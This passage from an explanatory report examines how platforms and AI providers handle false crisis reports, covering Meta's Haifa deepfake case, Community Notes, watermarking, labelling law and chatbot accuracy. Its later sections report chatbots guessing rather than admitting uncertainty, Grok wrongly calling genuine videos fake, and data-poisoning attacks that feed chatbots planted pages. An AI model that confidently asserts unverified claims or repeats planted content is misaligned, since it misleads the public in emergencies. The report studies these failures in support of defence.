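| Labelling the post "unconfirmed" | 0.2 | 0.05 | 20% |
| No longer recommending the post | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Labelling the post "false", or adding a note that debunks it | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90% |
| Removing the post | 0.8 | 20 | 96% |

A pause does very little harm if a bridge really has fallen, because anyone who wants to pass on the news still can. A "false" label on a true warning may persuade people to stay where they are, and removal keeps the warning from everyone who has not yet seen it. Removal also has to do more good than the milder options, not just more than inaction. On these figures, it does more good than taking the post out of recommendations only when p is above 98.5%.

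When a platform applies a decision about one video to copies of it, it has to be sure of both the decision and the match. Suppose it is 95% sure that a video is false and 90% sure that a second upload shows the same footage. Assuming that any upload that doesn't match is genuine, the platform can be only about 86% sure that the second upload is false. That is enough confidence to stop recommending the second upload but not to remove it.

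### How modest measures combine

The measures platforms can take without much confidence that a claim is false are also weak. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2022) modeled how false stories spread, using an approach inspired by research on infectious disease, and applied the model to 10.5 million tweets about false claims from the 2020 US election. In their simulations, commonly proposed measures were unlikely to achieve much alone, but a combination of them reduced the spread substantially.

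The table uses a simpler calculation to show how this can happen. It starts with 1,000 sharers and, as in the earlier example, every 100 people who share a report lead another 120 to share it. Each added measure makes people 10% less likely to reshare.

| Measures in place | New sharers per existing sharer | New sharers over two rounds | New sharers over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 2,640 | 31,200 |
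| One | 1.08 | 2,250 | 15,600 |
| Two | 0.97 | 1,920 | 8,600 |
| Three | 0.87 | 1,640 | 5,200 |

Two measures together make the report start to die out, which neither would do alone. The ten-round figures probably overstate the effect of weak measures, because very large cascades grow mainly through big accounts and so pass through few rounds. Over two rounds, one measure prevents only 15% of the new sharing and three prevent 38%.

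Timing matters as much as the number of measures. If the platform introduces all three after the fifth of ten rounds, about 17,400 more people will share the report, which is worse than using one measure from the start. A prompt that appears automatically within minutes can therefore reduce sharing more than several measures that must first be approved at a meeting.

Both calculations assume that the effects multiply, but in practice the effects may overlap, since the people who would heed a label may be the same people who would stop at a prompt. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also simulated the measures instead of testing them on users. Their simulation was of election rumours, which can last for weeks, while many false crisis events are over within an hour.

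### The Haifa video

In June 2025, Meta had most of these measures available but used none of them on a widely viewed fake video. The case is unusually well documented because it reached the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts. The Board described what happened in its March 2026 ruling, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the two countries exchanged strikes until a ceasefire on 24 June. On 15 June, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted a video of ruined buildings, smoke and rubble. The page presented itself as a news source, but the person posting was in the Philippines. Text over the picture gave the date and read "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The caption strung together headline phrases about the war, wildfires and world leaders. The post received more than 700,000 views, and several commenters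 pointed out that it was AI-generated.

Missiles were falling on Haifa at about that time, so the video counts as fabricated evidence of a real event. A reviewer who asked only whether Iran had attacked the city would have let it through. In a harder case from the same war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The prison had been attacked, but forensic analysts later judged the video to be probably AI-generated.

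Six users reported the Haifa post a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritize it for human review. On the day it appeared, a classifier (software that sorts posts into categories) also flagged it as possible misinformation and placed it in a queue for the independent fact-checkers Meta works with outside the United States. The fact-checkers never got to it, which the Board said was not unusual because Meta flags more posts than they can review.

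Even nine user reports can leave a platform aware that a post needs attention but not of what is wrong with it. The person who eventually appealed to the Board complained that Meta was allowing "terrorism acts" on its platform, and nothing in the complaint showed that they knew the video was fake.

#### The copy that matching missed

The news agency AFP had already identified a very similar video from TikTok as false and AI-generated. Stills from the AFP article matched frames of the Facebook post. If a fact-checker had rated the Facebook version false, Meta would have labelled it and shown it to fewer people. Meta copies such ratings only to posts that are identical or nearly identical, and the Oversight Board suggests that the added text may have prevented a match. Weeks later, the Board's researchers found several more versions and screenshots on Meta's platforms, none of them labelled.

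Wider matching would have caught more copies, but it could also have wrongly flagged news reports that show the fake to debunk it and users' posts asking whether the clip is real, since both share most of their frames with the original. A platform can reduce this risk by requiring a close match before it automatically labels a post "false" and using looser matches only to send posts to a reviewer or stop recommending them.

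#### The missing label

Meta has three labels for manipulated media. "AI Info" can appear automatically on still images if the file's metadata shows that AI made them, but on video and audio it depends on the poster disclosing the use of AI. "High Risk" is for altered material that is particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter, and "High Risk AI" also requires reliable signs of AI. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply these two labels, and only to posts that have been escalated to them. Nobody escalated the Haifa video until the Board chose the case, and by then the policy team thought it was too late for a label to be useful.

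A page posing as a news outlet was unlikely to disclose that its video was fake. The Board found that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label, which would have shown a warning to anyone trying to reshare the video but would not have reduced its distribution. Some Board members thought this was too little during a war and wanted Meta to also demote posts with such labels or remove them from recommendations.

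Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) defends leaving the video up on the ground that it was not likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, which is the company's test for removal. The Board agreed that the post did not meet that test, but criticised how Meta had reached its conclusion. Meta had not analysed the possible harm and had relied on the fact that none of its outside partners had raised the video. Some of those partners had told the Board that Meta was becoming less responsive to them.

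#### The accounts behind the page

After the Board asked who ran the page, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts. One had misrepresented its owner's identity, another belonged to the same person or organisation as an account that Meta had disabled, and the third had broken the spam rules by artificially boosting engagement. This removed the page and the video with it. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, Meta's scheme for paying creators.

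Meta could have investigated these accounts without determining whether the video was real. When a report is unverified, evidence about how accounts behave is often easier to get than evidence about the event, and it also applies to their later posts. It is less useful for accounts with an honest history, such as some that repeated the Pentagon headline in 2023.

#### A crisis protocol that changed little

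Meta had activated its Crisis Policy Protocol for both countries. It had also declared the war a "Trending Event", a designation meant to help fact-checkers find viral falsehoods. These steps released extra resources, but Meta told the Board that the protocol had not changed its automated moderation. The company judged the video with its usual models and thresholds.

How confident a platform needs to be before acting depends on the harms at stake, so it makes sense to change the thresholds for action in a crisis. A platform that normally has a person review a suspicious page once it reaches 500,000 views might lower that threshold to 50,000 during a war. The Oversight Board recommended that the protocol allow Meta to assign staff to find dangerous false reports quickly, check them in-house and investigate the accounts behind them, without waiting for outside partners.

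### Meta's response

The Board made seven recommendations. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, notes that the Board can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts but can only recommend changes to policy. Meta replied on 8 May 2026. Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, describes the reply from the Board's point of view in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

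| What the Board recommended | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| A separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Finding dangerous false reports in a crisis without relying on outside partners | Already part of its work |
| Stronger detection tools, visible provenance data, and watermarks on the output of Meta's own AI tools (three recommendations) | Partly implemented |
| Far more frequent use of the two "High Risk" labels | Assessing whether it is feasible |
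| Published penalties for not disclosing AI use | Assessing whether it is feasible |

Users may notice little change from a "partly implemented" recommendation, since Mansour describes Meta as still exploring better detection and stronger watermarks. He adds that some earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years. Meta has implemented, in full or in part, 75% of the recommendations the Board has made since 2021.

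Meta said that before critical events, its staff and outside experts list "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims" that its systems can then act on at scale. Like prebunking, this works for recurring rumours but not for a fake explosion that no one has thought of yet. Mansour makes a similar objection and asks for a response that isn't limited to crises Meta can predict.

The Board returned to the subject in September 2026 with *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (Oversight Board, 2026), which concerns a video that falsely showed a Scottish councillor making remarks about refugees. The councillor and one other person had reported the video, but again no human at Meta had reviewed it. The Board ordered Meta to remove it as hate speech and found the company's rules on labelling deepfakes inadequate. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin,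 2026) reports that this case and another decided the same day produced nine new recommendations, to which Meta had 60 days to respond. The councillor video dates from November 2025, before the Haifa ruling, so Meta's initial handling of it cannot show whether the company has improved since. The Board's assessment of the rules is better evidence, and it found them still inadequate in September 2026.

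### How a Community Note reaches readers

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and adopt a version of Community Notes, X's system for letting volunteers add context to posts. A volunteer writes a short note, other volunteers rate it, and an algorithm decides whether to show it to everyone, so nobody at the company has to judge what is true.

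The algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It tries to predict each rating from four numbers:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average of all ratings and i_u is how generous the rater tends to be. The rater's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings, is f_u, and f_n is how strongly the note appeals to one side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the others, and X publishes the note if i_n passes a set threshold. If 90 of 100 raters like a note but nearly all of them lean the same way, the algorithm can attribute their approval to f_u × f_n and keep i_n low. A note with less support can score higher if that support comes from both sides.

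The method also favours notes with many ratings, because it pulls i_n towards zero unless enough ratings push it away (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). This protects readers from notes that only a few people have endorsed, but in the first minutes of a crisis every note has few ratings.

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a report for the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours limited government, analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Only 9.6% were shown publicly, and raters had rejected another 4%. Almost 79% were still waiting for enough ratings or for support from raters on both sides, and the rest had no status yet. So when a note doesn't appear, raters have usually not reached a verdict on it, and it may be accurate.

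#### Where the time goes

de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, measured the delay for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. In the year to March 2025, the median time from an English-language post to its visible note was 15.6 hours. The Pentagon rumour took off at 10:06 a.m. and officials had denied it by 10:27. A note with the median delay would have appeared at about 1:40 the next morning.

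Purnell measured from when the note was written and found a median of about six hours to a first verdict. The two studies cover different periods and samples, so the difference between their figures is only a rough guide, but it suggests that more than half of the delay may pass before anyone has written the note. Rating takes up most of the rest. Of the human-written notes that reached a verdict, about one in six did so within two hours, while the slowest tenth took roughly 45 hours or more.

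The delay matters because notes work once they appear. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* found that a note cut later reposts by nearly half but total reposts by only a little over a tenth, because most reposting happened before the notes appeared.

#### Disasters and organised voting

The record is worse during disasters. De la Fuente and colleagues examined 50 widely shared posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the United States in autumn 2024. Together, the posts had more than 111 million views. Only five had a visible note, which took a median of 46 hours to appear, and half of the others had at least one proposed note that never gathered enough support. In a similar sample of false claims about who had shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, just over 20% of posts had a note.

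These samples are small, and the researchers chose posts that had spread widely, perhaps partly because no note had stopped them. The more useful finding is that for much of the hurricane sample, somebody had proposed a correction that the system had not shown.

Users can also vote a note down. An influencer who had called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured" weather event in several posts asked more than 100,000 followers to vote against the note on them. Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour and the note disappeared. Requiring agreement across viewpoints makes it harder for one side to publish a misleading note, but it also lets a determined group get an accurate one removed by rating it unhelpful.

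The need for agreement among raters should hinder corrections of a false report of a bridge collapse less than corrections about an election. ISD analysts reviewed the 25 proposed Community Notes about the 2024 US election that had the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate and necessary, but X had published only two of those 11. Corrections are likely to face the same problem when a false crisis event blames one political side for an attack.

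### AI note writers

Since 2025, X has also let developers connect AI models that write notes. X labels these notes as AI-created and puts them through the same human ratings as any others. In Purnell's data, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total, and their monthly share rose from 0.2% to 12.7%. According to the title of a May 2026 article cited by Li and Bakker, eight bots now write half of all Community Notes.

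X showed the public 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes. But the median time from writing to verdict was similar, at 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, and the difference was not statistically significant.

These comparisons are between notes on different posts, and AI writers may work on easier ones. To avoid this problem, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that users had flagged, one model searched the web and X for evidence. A second model then wrote a note, unless it decided the post didn't need one, which happened about a third of the time. The researchers used more than 108,000 ratings to compare the system's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

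Raters of all political leanings gave the AI notes better ratings on average than the human ones. The advantage was about ten percentage points among centrists and shrank towards the extremes, especially on the right. But X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, the reverse of the pattern in Purnell's data. This is probably because the AI notes tended to appear later and collect fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. An AI writer can work on a post only after enough users have flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, people had written theirs first in 66% of cases. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

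The results by topic are less encouraging for false crisis events. The AI writer did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources already exist, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker point out that their system had no specialised tools for recognising such material. Web search is also less useful for a new report of an explosion, because in the first ten minutes the rumour may be all that anyone has published. An AI writer could still help later by finding the fire department's denial and attaching it to hundreds of posts.

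Raters were also more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. In a crisis, such notes would compete for raters' attention with notes about real threats. AI notes require fewer ratings, 304 for each one X shows, compared with 908 for each human note. But when the number of notes grows faster than the number of raters, a larger number of accurate notes go unseen while they wait for ratings. X could put notes on fast-spreading crisis reports first in the queue, which would get them rated sooner without lowering the standard for publishing them.

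### Crisis load in the 2026 Iran war

The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, tested this system under heavy load. False footage of explosions in Tel Aviv and Iranian missiles hitting American warships spread immediately. Some of it came from other wars or video games, and some was AI-generated. The US think tank Brookings found more than 5,000 Community Notes that mentioned AI after the war started. These made up 7% to 8% of all notes over about two months, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election.

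These figures count suspected cases, and a note that calls a video AI-generated may be wrong. The search terms also included "bot", "claude" and "gemini", so some of the notes were probably about something else. Still, loose search terms are unlikely to explain all of such a large rise. Over the same period, the share of notes that raters found helpful fell.

Brookings notes that, even with better notes, a company that relies on volunteers cannot control how many turn up in a crisis or what they choose to rate, whereas a company with its own moderators can reassign them. The algorithm also applies the same test during a crisis as at any other time. Volunteers may lack good detection tools or the experience to doubt them. During the war, some online investigators used supposed AI detectors to dismiss authentic images. Grok, X's chatbot, wrongly flagged videos of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin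 Netanyahu, as deepfakes, and rumours about his whereabouts followed.

A platform that relies on notes therefore still needs a small staff for emergencies. The staff could point raters to notes on the most-viewed posts and switch on prompts for posts about a particular place. They would not have to write corrections.

### Withholding payments

Some people post false war footage for money. X shares revenue with creators according to how many people see their posts, so a dramatic fake can pay better than a cautious report. The company announced that it would suspend creators from revenue sharing for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without saying so.

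Suspending a creator's payments does not stop a video already in circulation, but it does not have to be fast. A suspension imposed after 15 hours still costs the creator three months of income, whereas a prompt that late is nearly useless. A mistaken suspension also does less harm. A photographer who loses the payment for genuine footage has a real grievance, but the public has still seen the footage, and X can pay the money back.

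The rule's main weakness is how X detects violations. Brookings notes that X relies on metadata, which people can remove from a file, and on Community Notes rated helpful, which are rare. If one fake in ten gets such a note, as with the false hurricane posts, a creator who also removes the metadata can expect to post about ten fakes before X catches one. The rule does not cover old footage passed off as new or invented disasters outside war, and it would not deter a government that spreads fakes for military reasons.

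A platform could instead hold back the earnings from any fast-spreading crisis post until somebody has checked the claim, and release them if it proves true. A mistake would delay a payment, so the platform could do this even when p is low. Holding back earnings would also remove part of the reward for being first to post about an unconfirmed disaster.

### The cost of slowing true reports

Every measure so far will sometimes catch a true report. The day after Iran shot down flight 752 in 2020, a resident's video of a missile exploding beside the airliner was the kind of post these measures target. It was dramatic and alarming, and officials contradicted it. A platform that removed whatever the authorities denied would have helped hide the cause of 176 deaths, while one that asked users to pause before sharing would have delayed the video by seconds.

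Even a gentle measure can do more harm than good if a platform applies it to every post. In the earlier example of a real earthquake, 2% of the clips were fake. If a platform put a prompt on every clip, p would be 2%, well below the 9% in the table, and the total harm would be about five times the benefit. The same prompt would be well worth using on clips of an invented earthquake. The platform therefore needs some reason to single out a post.

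A platform has evidence that an outside agency lacks. When something explodes in a busy city, many people nearby normally upload their own footage within minutes. If thousands of accounts are sharing copies of one file and nobody nearby has posted anything else, the estimated probability that the claim is false should rise. This test fails where witnesses cannot get online, as in Iran during the internet blackouts of June 2025, and a forger with several accounts can now defeat it by posting fake footage from several angles. An unknown account with few followers is a poor warning sign, because most eyewitnesses have one. Signs of deception, such as a false identity or a page posing as a newsroom, are more useful because they do not count against a passer-by with a phone.

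Platforms can also limit the damage when they guess wrong. They can remove a post from recommendations but keep it visible to the poster's followers and to anyone who searches for the place. They can avoid delaying private messages, which people use to warn their families. Restrictions should expire after an hour or two unless a person renews them. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes an altered protest video that Meta's systems had made less visible to users outside the United States. The video then entered a queue for fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. It was misleading, but a genuine video could have waited in the same queue.

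## What AI providers can do

A company's generative AI tools may have made the images or video presented as evidence of a false crisis event. The company can mark the files its tools produce so that others can recognise them as AI-generated. People may also ask its chatbot whether the event is real, and the company has to keep the chatbot's answers from going beyond what anyone yet knows.

### Signed metadata

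Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The main standard for signing it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and the signed records are known as Content Credentials. They work in four steps:

1. The tool writes a record, called a manifest, of what made the file and when.
2. It calculates a hash of the content, a short code that changes if the content does, and puts it in the manifest.
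3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the provider.
4. Anyone who checks the file recalculates the hash and tests the signature. If both match, the record came from that provider and nobody has altered the content since.

Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard, so Content Credentials can also provide evidence that a photograph is genuine. The signature identifies who signed the image, but it can't show that the scene in it happened.

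Ordinary actions such as uploading, resizing, changing the format or taking a screenshot can remove or break the provenance record, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's watermark for images. After the generator finishes an image, a separate encoder adds a pattern too slight for people to see. A matching decoder later looks for that pattern. The developers have to decide how strong a signal counts as a detection and when the decoder should give no answer.

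The encoder works on finished images, so it can work with any generator, including other companies' generators. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners.

| What happens to an image | Content Credentials | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Often survives |
| A platform converts the file on upload | Often lost | Often survives |
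| Someone edits it lightly in a tool that ignores the standard | Lost or no longer valid | Often survives |
| Someone crops or compresses it heavily | Lost or no longer valid | May become undetectable |

Providers can combine signed metadata with a watermark that points to a copy of that metadata stored elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, the Microsoft Research report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) modelled 60 combinations of signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints (stored summaries of a file's content) under realistic attacks. Only 20 gave high confidence, and these had either intact signed metadata that matched the content or a watermark leading to such metadata. Microsoft recommends that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic specialists.

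### Why a missing mark proves little

OpenAI says its checker may find nothing in a file that its tools made, because the file may predate the marks or come from an unsupported product, or later changes may have destroyed the signal. The forger may also have used another company's tool.

In the earlier example, an earthquake produces 10,000 clips, 200 of them fake. If 80% of the fakes come from tools that add a watermark, and 70% of those watermarks survive, a detector would find 112 fakes and miss 88. Fakes would then make up 0.9% of the clips without a watermark, compared with 2% of all clips. If half of the 10,000 clips were fake, 31% of those without a watermark would still be fake at the same rates.

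Finding a mark is much stronger evidence that AI was involved, but not that the scene is false. OpenAI's checker can't distinguish between a picture made entirely with OpenAI's tool and one in which the tool edited only a small part. A resident might use AI to brighten a night-time photograph of a bridge that really has collapsed. If 1% of the 9,800 genuine clips had been through such a tool and kept its mark, 98 genuine clips would be marked, and only 53% of all marked clips would be fakes.

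### Asking a provider whether it made a file

Anyone can now use a public detector to answer part of this question within moments. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Before then, only selected testers could use the site (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

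| Detector | Whose marks it reads | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow | Images, video and audio |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI | Images, audio and PDFs |
| Meta's research demo | Meta AI | Images |

*Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) mentions the Meta tool. None of the three tools covers every generator, so a responder may have to try several. According to IPTC (2026), a body that sets technical standards for news media, providers who sign the EU's code of practice must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. A shared system could send each query to the right detector, or a readable marker in the file could show which one to use.

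Text is much harder to check. OpenAI has begun watermarking ChatGPT's text in the EU by subtly adjusting its choice of words. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human text, its detection rate for watermarked passages ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark for the languages with lower rates. The EU code doesn't require a watermark on text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, so it wouldn't require one on a one-line report of an explosion like the one that started the Pentagon rumour.

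#### What a provider could add

A provider that has kept fingerprints of its output might recognise a picture even after the marks are gone. Resizing or recompressing a picture changes its fingerprint only slightly, so the provider can compare it with the stored ones. But the more fingerprints the provider stores, the more likely a false match becomes. If it has a billion fingerprints and each comparison has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, an unrelated picture will produce one false match on average. Keeping the chance of any false match below 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100 billion per comparison.

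In an emergency, the provider could narrow the search by time. The Lancaster bridge picture supposedly showed damage from an earthquake that night, so its maker had probably generated or edited it within the previous few hours. Searching a million recent files instead of a billion would reduce the expected number of false matches to one per thousand queries, but the search would miss a picture that somebody had prepared in advance.

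The time of creation could be the most useful part of a provider's answer. If the provider's records show that its tool made a picture two hours before the reported explosion, the picture can't be a photograph of the explosion. The provider could confirm this without naming the user. For an urgent query, the responder should send the earliest copy available, ideally the original file, and ask whether the tool made it and when.

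#### Privacy and access

Keeping a copy or fingerprint of everything people make puts privacy at risk, because the files may include a journalist's unpublished work or private family pictures. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the EU's code for providers and users of generative AI, makes fingerprinting and logging optional. A provider that uses them must limit them to outputs, give users control over what it records, and delete the data once it has served its purpose. The code doesn't call for providers to keep prompts.

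It also protects people who submit files for checking. Providers must delete a file immediately after the check and may not use it for unrelated purposes. On request, they must supply a digitally signed result with a hash of the file and the time of the check. An agency could publish that result with its denial so others could confirm which file it tested.

Signatories have to give police, regulators, news organisations and fact-checkers free access without volume limits. Fire services and railways are not on that list, but they can use the public tools. OpenAI's higher limits are for public-interest work such as newsroom verification, and exclude general business use. Emergency services and infrastructure operators would benefit from arranging access before they need it.

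These measures help little with open-weight models, because their developers receive no record of what users make and can't ensure that every copy adds a mark. The code encourages developers to build watermarking into the model itself. But providers of models with a free and open-source licence need only advise people, in the documentation, against removing metadata marks, while other providers must prohibit it.

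### Rules on realistic disaster footage

A provider can also refuse to generate a picture of a false crisis. Its rules generally have to prohibit deception rather than all pictures of disasters, because film-makers and emergency trainers need realistic ones. Google's December 2024 prohibited use policy, for example, bars people from deceptively claiming that generated content was created solely by a human. However, a provider that receives a request for a picture of a ruined bridge usually does not see the caption that somebody later adds.

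Limited evidence suggests that filters stop few such requests. The commercial generators in RA-Bench made nearly all the crisis videos researchers requested, though the generators' rules may allow such scenes. In a smaller but more direct test in October 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked OpenAI's video tool Sora to illustrate 20 false news claims, and it produced convincing videos for 16. OpenAI has since discontinued Sora, and the result may not hold for other tools.

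Providers could focus on combinations of requested elements that have few honest uses. A collapsing bridge is an ordinary film scene, but a request to show a real, named bridge collapsing, with a broadcaster's logo and a "live" banner, is more suspicious. Refusing to add the logo would hardly affect most film-makers, and it would deny forgers one of the signs that make people trust a poor-quality image.

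### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems placed on the market from that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

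The code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies one way to comply with Article 50. For most images, audio and video, it requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) notes that marking and detection must still work after changes such as screenshots and resizing. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission stresses that Article 50 is binding either way.

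By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which makes Grok, is not on the list, so it has to show by other means that its marking is adequate.

Article 50 also requires "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI in their work, to disclose deepfakes. The definition of a deepfake covers realistic false images of existing places as well as people, so it would include a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon. The requirement does not apply to someone who makes such an image for personal, non-professional reasons. It probably does apply to a page that earns money by posing as a newsroom, but such a page is unlikely to label its fakes.

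China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms a larger role. AI services must add visible or audible labels to content that could mislead the public, and put a record of its origin in the metadata. Platforms then have to check uploads and use one of three labels:

| What the platform finds | What it tells users |
|---|---|
| Metadata marking the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
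| No such metadata, but the poster says AI made it | It may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but signs of AI generation | It is suspected of being AI-generated |

The graded wording lets a platform warn people in a crisis without claiming certainty, but the third label depends on detection software, which makes errors. A service may supply a file without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but it must keep records of who received the file for at least six months. Those records could help investigators trace a forgery. The EU code leaves this kind of tracing optional.

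Both systems tell people how somebody made a file but, as with the labelled post in Chongqing, not whether the event happened.

### Why chatbots get breaking news wrong

Many people now put that question to a chatbot. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*, summarising a June 2026 Pew Research Center report, says that about 49% of American adults use chatbots, but only 29% of those users trust the information they get.

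A chatbot's training data ends before a new event begins, so for breaking news it has to search the web and answer from what it finds. Like X's AI note writers, it may at first find only the rumour, and many pages repeating one post can look like wide agreement. Stockwell (2026), in *Riot Starter*, calls such gaps in coverage "information voids" and warns that hostile actors can exploit them.

Some of the pages a chatbot finds may have been published to mislead it. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, lists data-poisoning attacks on chatbots among the new threats in 2025 elections. In a German study of 675 news queries to five AI systems, summarised by EU DisinfoLab, Claude several times cited websites from the Pravda network, which is linked to the Kremlin. The study examined which sources the systems used, so it doesn't show how often their answers were false.

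Training can also encourage a model to answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), argue that common tests reward guessing. Suppose a model scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −k for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is q, answering pays when:

q > k / (1 + k)

Many tests don't penalize wrong answers, so a model can improve its expected score by guessing whenever it has some chance of being right. If a correct answer gained one point, a wrong answer lost nine, and declining to answer scored zero, the model should answer only when it was more than 90% sure. A provider could require that level of confidence for questions about reported attacks without requiring it for questions about recipes.

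#### What the tests found

NewsGuard's yearly audit shows that chatbots repeat more false claims when they answer more often. The company asked ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share that declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025) records the increase in false claims as a potential hazard.

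The remaining responses, which debunked the claim, rose from 51% to 65%. Of the 31 percentage points that had been refusals, about 14 became correct answers and 17 became false ones. For someone asking about a gas leak, a refusal would probably have been safer than an answer with that chance of being false.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. The questions covered news in general, and questions about breaking events may be harder to answer.

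Chatbots have particular trouble recognising AI-generated images and video. In a test published in January 2026, NewsGuard tested three chatbots on videos made with OpenAI's Sora, without the visible watermark. Grok failed to recognise them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Google's Gemini 78%. The test was small, and the companies have released newer models since. But ChatGPT's result shows that a chatbot may not recognise even videos made with its own company's tool. A chatbot should run a proper watermark check where one is available, and otherwise say that it can't tell.

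### Grok during the 2026 Iran war

Grok's errors matter more than most because people can question it under a post on X, where everyone can see the reply. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined about 130,000 posts involving Grok from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. When users asked about an AI-generated video of a bombed airport, Grok's answers alternated between confirming and denying the damage, sometimes within the same minute.

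In the 2026 war, Grok made the opposite mistake and called the genuine Netanyahu videos fake. Brookings reports that this fuelled the rumours about his whereabouts. A recent video would normally be good evidence against a rumour that a leader is missing. Grok undermined that evidence, and anyone who wanted to keep the rumour going could cite the chatbot.

The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* describes another case, in which Grok called a genuine Metropolitan Police video of a London protest fake, a claim that drew two million views. Grok also made the opposite error, accepting a deepfake image of the Bondi Beach shooting in Australia as authentic. These are selected failures, so they don't give an error rate, but they show why making a chatbot more suspicious of video would not be enough. It would catch more fakes but also make more mistakes like the Netanyahu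 one.

### Whether talking to an AI corrects false beliefs

Once reliable evidence exists, chatbots can be good at explaining it. In a 2024 study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI model then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up work in which the effect disappeared when the model tried to persuade people without counterevidence.

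Early in a crisis, such as ten minutes after a reported explosion, a chatbot may have no evidence against the report. Once the fire department has inspected the site, the chatbot can share the findings and answer the doubts of people who have read a denial but still aren't convinced.

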